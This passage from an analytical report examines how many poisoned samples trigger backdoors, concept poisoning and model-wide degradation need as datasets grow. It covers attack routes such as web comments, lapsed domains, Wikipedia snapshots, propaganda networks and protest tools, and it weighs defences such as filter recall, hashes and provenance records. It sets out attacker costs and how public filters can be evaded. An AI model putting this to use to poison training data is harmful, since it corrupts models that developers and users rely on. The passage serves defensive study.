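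After a rollback, the developer has to find the poison and train again without it. In *Delta-Influence* (2024), researchers used as little as one affected test example to trace a fault to the training samples responsible, then retrained without them. But *Potion* (2024) warns that any poison the developer misses will still harm the retrained model. A filter therefore has to be very thorough against attacks that need few samples. Shan and colleagues tested one that removed training pairs on which a clean model made unusually large errors. It caught 47% of 300 Nightshade samples, and the remaining 159 were more than enough for the attack to work.

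### Behaviours that come back

A repaired model may pass every test and still be easy to corrupt again. The evidence comes from concept erasure, in which developers try to stop an image model from drawing something. Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Erased but Recoverable*, erased "gun" from Stable Diffusion and then fine-tuned the model on four pictures of a dog. The rate at which the model drew guns rose from 2% to 24% with one erasure method and from 0% to 14% with another. The fine-tuning had nothing to do with guns, so the erasure must have left much of the concept in place.

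A planted behaviour might be less likely to return than an erased concept such as guns, because the model learned about guns from its original training data, whereas an attacker may have supplied only a few hundred samples. A repair may also last longer if it teaches the model the correct picture of a dog than if it only blocks a wrong one. Souly and colleagues' German backdoor seems more likely to return, because the corrective examples discouraged the behaviour without showing the model a correct response to the trigger. The researchers didn't report whether the German answers returned after further training. To check, a developer could fine-tune a copy of the repaired model on unrelated data and then try the trigger again.

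## What growing datasets change for attackers and defenders

Repairs to a poisoned model can miss damage or wear off, so developers would rather keep poison out of the training set. As the dataset grows, the number of poison samples an attack needs and the number an attacker can insert may both change.

### Ten times more data

Suppose a dataset grows tenfold and nothing else about training changes. What this means for the attacker depends on the goal:

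| Attacker's goal | Poison samples needed afterwards | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger backdoor | About the same number, at most about twice as many | Fairly strong for simple behaviours: 72 pretrained language models, plus fine-tuning runs |
| Concept poisoning | About ten times as many, if clean data on the concept also grows tenfold | Limited: one straight line, measured on one fairly small image model |
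| Whole-model degradation | About ten times as many for the same damage | Weak: mostly theory, with no direct test |

The "at most about twice" estimate comes from the pretraining runs, which are consistent with values of β up to 0.33, and 10^0.33 is about 2.1.

Real datasets are already far larger than those in these experiments. The *synthetic pretraining tracker*, a public table of figures for open-weight models up to February 2026, lists 15.6 trillion training tokens for Llama 3.1 in 2024 and 36 trillion for Qwen3 in 2025. The Qwen3 figure is nearly 140 times the largest dataset that Souly and colleagues used. If 250 documents were scattered through 36 trillion tokens, they would be about 144 billion tokens apart on average, compared with one billion in that dataset.

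If the required number grew at the fastest rates consistent with the experiments, an attacker would need roughly 800 to 1,300 documents for a dataset of that size. That would still be a tiny share, but nobody has tested whether forgetting raises the number further when poisoned documents are so far apart. The uncertainty is greatest for small models. Qwen3's developers trained even their 0.6-billion-parameter version on the full 36 trillion tokens, or 60,000 tokens per parameter, while Souly and colleagues tested no more than 40 tokens per parameter.

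### Where the extra data comes from

Souly and colleagues argue that growth helps the attacker, because a fixed number of samples is easier to slip into a larger dataset. This depends on the source of the new data. If a developer collects ten times as many pages from the same open web, it will pick up roughly ten times as many of the attacker's pages, so someone who wants a trigger backdoor has to plant only about a tenth as many. For concept poisoning and whole-model degradation, the amount of poison needed also grows tenfold, so the attacker has to plant as many pages as before.

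If the new data comes from sources that outsiders can't write to, such as licensed books, a trigger backdoor remains about as hard as before, and the other two attacks become about ten times harder.

The prices that Carlini and colleagues collected for lapsed web domains allow a rough check. For each image dataset, they worked out what share of the pictures an attacker could control for $1,000. Multiplying by the dataset's size gives the number of pictures:

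| Dataset | Pictures | Share for $1,000 | Pictures for $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CC-3M (2018) | 3.3 million | 0.08% | about 2,600 |
| Conceptual 12M (2021) | 12 million | 0.12% | about 14,000 |
| LAION-400M (2021) | 408 million | 0.05% | about 200,000 |
| COYO-700M (2022) | 747 million | 0.10% | about 750,000 |
| LAION-2B-en (2022) | 2.3 billion | 0.01% | about 230,000 |

The same money buys control of about 90 times as many images in the largest dataset as in the smallest, but only an eighth of the share. Attacks that need a fixed number of poisoned images therefore became much cheaper as datasets grew, while attacks that need a fixed share became more expensive. The shares are minimums, and age complicates the comparison because older datasets contain more lapsed domains.

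Even a small part of such a purchase could do damage. Carlini and colleagues simulated an attack on a CLIP-style model by replacing 1,000 pictures in LAION-400M (0.00025% of the dataset) and leaving the captions unchanged. The model then misclassified a chosen picture 60% of the time. A similar attack made a safety filter flag a chosen picture as unsafe over 90% of the time.

### Machine-generated text

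Much of the recent growth in language-model training data comes from other models. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes models trained on 22 trillion tokens, about 10 trillion of them synthetic. Outsiders can still influence synthetic text, because it is often made from sources they can edit. NVIDIA, for example, made 2.1 trillion tokens for one of its Nemotron models by having another model rephrase web pages.

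Whether poison survives synthetic rewriting depends on its type. Graf and colleagues tested several types and found that about two-thirds of false or slanted claims came out intact, while gibberish did not. This makes sense, since a model asked to rephrase a page will keep its claims but drop gibberish. Rewriting therefore tends to remove the gibberish backdoor, the attack with the best evidence that the number of poisoned samples needed stays constant as datasets grow.

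Rewriting could also repeat a planted claim many times. *It's All Training* (2026) presents SYNTH, a fully synthetic corpus generated from only 50,000 Wikipedia articles. Models have trained on 200 billion tokens of it, an average of 4 million per article. If a well-timed attacker could alter 6.5% of these articles, the earlier estimate for English Wikipedia, about 3,250 would be exposed. The true number is probably lower, because many editors watch articles this important. Still, an attacker would have few articles to target in such a corpus, and each could influence a large amount of training text.

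*K2-Horizon* leaves most of its synthetic data unverified and treats wrong answers as ordinary label noise, because discarding them would also discard useful text. This is sensible for scattered mistakes, which pull the model in different directions. But large models' tolerance for such random errors is little evidence that they can tolerate poison samples, which all pull in the same direction.

### From a web comment to a training document

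Graf and colleagues also estimated how often text that a stranger posts on someone else's web page ends up in a training set. They studied public comments, using 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public web archive that many developers start from, and the filters from Dolma 3, an open data pipeline. They replaced existing comments in copies of the pages instead of posting real ones.

The estimate multiplies three probabilities. About 3.4% of the pages had comments, 71.9% of the inserted comments survived the conversion of the page to plain text, and 5.5% of those pages passed the filters:

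0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013.

At that rate, an attacker would have to try to poison about 190,000 pages to get 250 poisoned pages into the training set. Graf and colleagues give a range of 100,000 to one million, which they consider achievable with automated posting.

That range may overstate the work, because it includes attempts on pages that have no comments, and an attacker can see which pages accept them. If the 3.4% is left out, about 6,300 successfully posted comments would be enough, provided the crawler collects all those pages.

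However, 250 comments contain much less poison than the 250 documents in the pretraining experiments, because the comments averaged 37.5 words, or perhaps 50 tokens, while the documents averaged 1,680 tokens. A fairer comparison uses the slanted brand opinions that Graf and colleagues planted themselves. In their 1.3-billion-parameter model, about 520,000 poison tokens shifted the preference by 11 percentage points, and instruction tuning then reduced the shift to about two points. To supply that many tokens in comments, an attacker would have to post about 260,000 comments so that about 10,000 survive. A botnet could still do this, but it would take a sustained campaign.

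Moderation would raise the number further, since the study used archived pages, which don't include comments that a site had blocked. Other developers' filters may be stricter or looser than Dolma 3's.

Placing poisoned text in advertisements turned out not to work, because most large crawlers save a page's code without running it, and an advert's text appears only when a browser runs the code.

Carlini and colleagues found that 22 of the 35 non-English Wikipedias they analysed were easier to poison than the English one, with a median of 8.2% of articles exposed and a maximum of 25.3%. There is also less clean text in these languages, so an attack that must make up a certain share of the text on a subject needs fewer poisoned samples.

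### Attempts outside the laboratory

Carlini and colleagues looked for signs that someone had already bought expired domains to poison CC-3M or LAION-400M, and found none. The only suspicious domain belonged to a speculator who returned an advert for every image request.

State propaganda is the best-documented case so far. *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), by the Atlantic Council's influence-operations research group DFRLab, searched Common Crawl for pages from Pravda, a network of pro-Kremlin websites that publishes in bulk and probably targets language models. The archive held 37 of the network's English-language pages in November 2024 and roughly 40,000 a year later, still a tiny share of the about 2 billion items in a single monthly crawl. If filters let through 5.5% of those 40,000 pages, as they did with the comment pages, about 2,200 would reach a training set.

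Pravda's pages spread opinions and have no trigger, so comparing 2,200 with 250 would be misleading. The amount of other text on the same subject probably matters more. DFRLab makes this point about the false story of American biological weapons laboratories in Ukraine, which received little reporting from outside Russia.

DFRLab tested whether archived propaganda reaches a model by giving Llama 3.1 405B the openings of known articles and checking whether it continued them. The model completed an article on the laboratories from the Russian broadcaster RT almost word for word. Common Crawl had archived that article at least 17 times in 2023. But the model reproduced nothing from a site run by Doppelgänger, another Russian operation, although the archive held nearly 10,000 of its pages. DFRLab concludes that being in the archive doesn't guarantee being in the training data. That is surely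 right, but the failed test doesn't prove that Meta's filters removed the pages, because models train on a lot of text that they can't reproduce. Most of Pravda's output is too recent for this model, so its effect remains unknown.

Other campaigns may not target training. Novak (2026), in *Israel Seeds Internet With Articles From Opaque Group to Influence AI Chatbots*, reports that Israel has paid for online articles in the hope that chatbots will pick them up. Chatbots that search the web can repeat such articles without being trained on them. Schneier on Security's *Poisoning AI Training Data* quotes a journalist who invented a ranking of hot-dog-eating technology reporters and saw leading chatbots repeat it in less than 24 hours. Pretraining takes far longer, so the chatbots must have found the page by searching. When a chatbot searches the web, one page can be enough, regardless of the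 size of the training set.

None of these cases involves a trigger backdoor in a released model, but one could easily have gone unnoticed.

### What a filter has to catch

If an attacker plants N documents, the developer uses a fraction s of the crawl, and a filter catches a fraction r of the poison, the number left is

N · s · (1 − r).

With 2,500 planted documents and the whole crawl in use (s = 1), the filter must catch more than 90% to leave fewer than 250. Even that isn't clearly safe. The pretraining experiments succeeded with 250 documents and failed with 100, so a cautious defender would aim for 100:

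| Planted documents | Catch rate that leaves 250 | Catch rate that leaves 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | 90% | 96% |
| 25,000 | 99% | 99.6% |
| 250,000 | 99.9% | 99.96% |

A developer who enlarges the training set by using half of the crawl instead of a twentieth raises s in the formula tenfold. This also raises the number of poison documents tenfold, without the attacker doing anything more.

In a test by Graf and colleagues, ordinary quality filters dropped 94.5% of the pages with planted comments, even though they weren't designed to detect poison. That would be enough, or nearly enough, to stop an attacker who plants 2,500 documents. But the attacker can offset the filtering by planting about 18 times as many, which may take little effort if a program does the posting. Dolma 3's filters are also public, so an attacker can check a text against them before posting it. The filters could then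 catch almost none of that attacker's documents, regardless of their average catch rate across all attackers.

A filter that removes only half the poison is more useful against attacks that need a share of the training set than against attacks that need a fixed number of samples. An attacker trying to degrade the whole model already needs an enormous amount of poison, and the filter doubles that amount. If the filter removes half of 1,000 backdoor documents, the remaining 500 are still more than enough to plant the backdoor.

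### Searching for a few hundred documents

Developers usually judge a filter by whether the remaining data trains a better model. That test wouldn't show whether the filter had missed 250 poisoned documents. A defender needs to know what fraction of poisoned documents the filter catches (its recall) when they are extremely rare.

Developers are unlikely to find poisoned documents by reading a random sample. If a dataset of one billion documents contains 250 poisoned ones, a random sample of 10,000 has a 0.25% chance of including any. If the dataset grows to ten billion documents and still contains 250 poisoned ones, the chance falls to 0.025%. A developer could instead add harmless marked documents to a copy of the raw crawl and count how many get through the filtering pipeline. This directly measures the pipeline's recall, the share of poisoned documents it removes, but only for poison that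 resembles the marked documents.

A pipeline that already rejects most of the documents it collects can tolerate many false alarms, even when there are too many to check by hand. For example, a filter that wrongly flags 1% of a billion clean documents would discard 10 million of them to remove 250 poisoned ones.

Deduplication, the removal of repeated text, caught none of the repeated comments in the comment study because it compared whole documents and each comment was on a different page. Comparing paragraphs would catch identical comments, but not ones that a language model had reworded. Graf and colleagues suggest other measures, such as removing comments before training or treating them with more suspicion than the rest of the page. WordPress runs 85.2% of the pages with comments that they found, so stricter default settings there would also prevent much of this kind of poisoning.

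When a dataset consists of web addresses, a cryptographic hash (a short fingerprint of a file) lets users check that a picture hasn't changed since the dataset's makers saw it. This check stops the lapsed-domain attack completely, but it also discards pictures that changed for harmless reasons, such as resizing. Of CC-3M's 3.3 million pictures, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. Most of the other 1.8 million had probably changed harmlessly.

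Wikipedia could randomise the order in which it takes snapshots of its articles. Carlini and colleagues calculate that spreading the snapshots over 24 hours would protect 89.5% of articles from a malicious edit. At that rate, about 260 of 2,500 malicious edits would still get into the snapshots.

Records of where each document came from become more valuable as developers share data. According to *Motif 3* (2026), about 70% of that model's 12.5 trillion training tokens come from one public collection released by NVIDIA. Poison in a collection like this could reach every model built on it. With good records, once someone found the poisoned documents, every developer could remove them. Developers could also use the records to limit how many documents any single website contributes. If the limit were ten, an attacker would need at least 25 websites to plant 250 documents.

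Developers would also do better to state the risk as a number of documents than as a percentage. In a dataset of ten billion documents, keeping unverified sources below 0.001% still allows up to 100,000 unverified documents. It would be more useful to estimate how many documents one outsider could plausibly get past the filters, and compare that with the smallest number known to work in an attack.

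### Artists and protesters

Some artists poison their pictures with Nightshade to discourage companies from training on them without permission, rather than to take control of a model. Users downloaded the tool 250,000 times within five days of its release in January 2024. By 2025, Nightshade and Glaze, a related tool that hides an artist's style from AI models, had almost nine million downloads combined, according to the University of Cambridge. University of Chicago Magazine reports almost seven million for Glaze alone, which would leave roughly two million for Nightshade if the figures date from about the same time.

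Downloads don't show how many pictures people have posted, but they suggest how a crowd could supply a number that a single attacker would struggle to produce. If 250,000 people each posted four poisoned pictures, the total would be a million, or under 0.2% of a dataset of 600 million. Under the 2% rule, corrupting "dragon" in that dataset would take about 12,500 poisoned pictures of dragons, just over 1% of the million. If the dataset and the number of dragon pictures in it grew tenfold, it would take 12.5% of the million. The estimate assumes that the poisoned dragon pictures all push the model towards the same substitute. If independent artists chose different substitutes, their pictures would reinforce each other less.

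Limits on each source also hardly affect a crowd. Detection of the poison is a more serious obstacle. LightShed, a tool built by researchers at Cambridge and two other universities, identified Nightshade pictures with 99.98% accuracy and could strip out the changes. If it also catches 99.98% of poisoned pictures, about 200 in a million would get through. The filter that Shan and colleagues tested caught 47%, which would leave 530,000. However, LightShed learned from published examples of known tools, so a new version of Nightshade might escape it for a while.

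Similar efforts exist for text. *This free font "poisons" AI* (Foley, 2026) describes ShieldFont, a typeface meant to spoil text for unauthorised AI training. Poison Fountain, which launched in January 2026, asks website owners to hide links that lead AI crawlers to an endless supply of faulty code. Futurism reports that the project's organisers want to damage AI systems generally, and that nobody knows how many sites will join or how easily companies can filter out the code.

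SC Media's *Poison Fountain initiative aims to disrupt AI training data* says that the project drew on research showing how little poison an attack needs. That research only loosely fits the project's aim, because damaging a model's general performance probably requires poisoning a certain share of the data rather than a small number of documents. A share of 0.1% of 22 trillion tokens would be 22 billion tokens, or about 13 million documents of the length used in the backdoor experiments, and even that might do little harm. The organisers would need less if they only wanted to make a model worse at programming, because the effect would then depend mainly on the ratio of faulty to clean code.

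Owners of a dataset can also poison it to find out who uses it. In *Winter Soldier*, Bouaziz, Videau and colleagues (2026) altered a protected dataset so that a language model trained on it learns a hidden behaviour, which the owner can later test for in a suspect model. The owner can easily get poisoned samples into someone else's training set, because they are already part of the data that person or company takes. If such a mark behaves like a trigger backdoor, it should also survive when the taker mixes the stolen data into a much larger collection.
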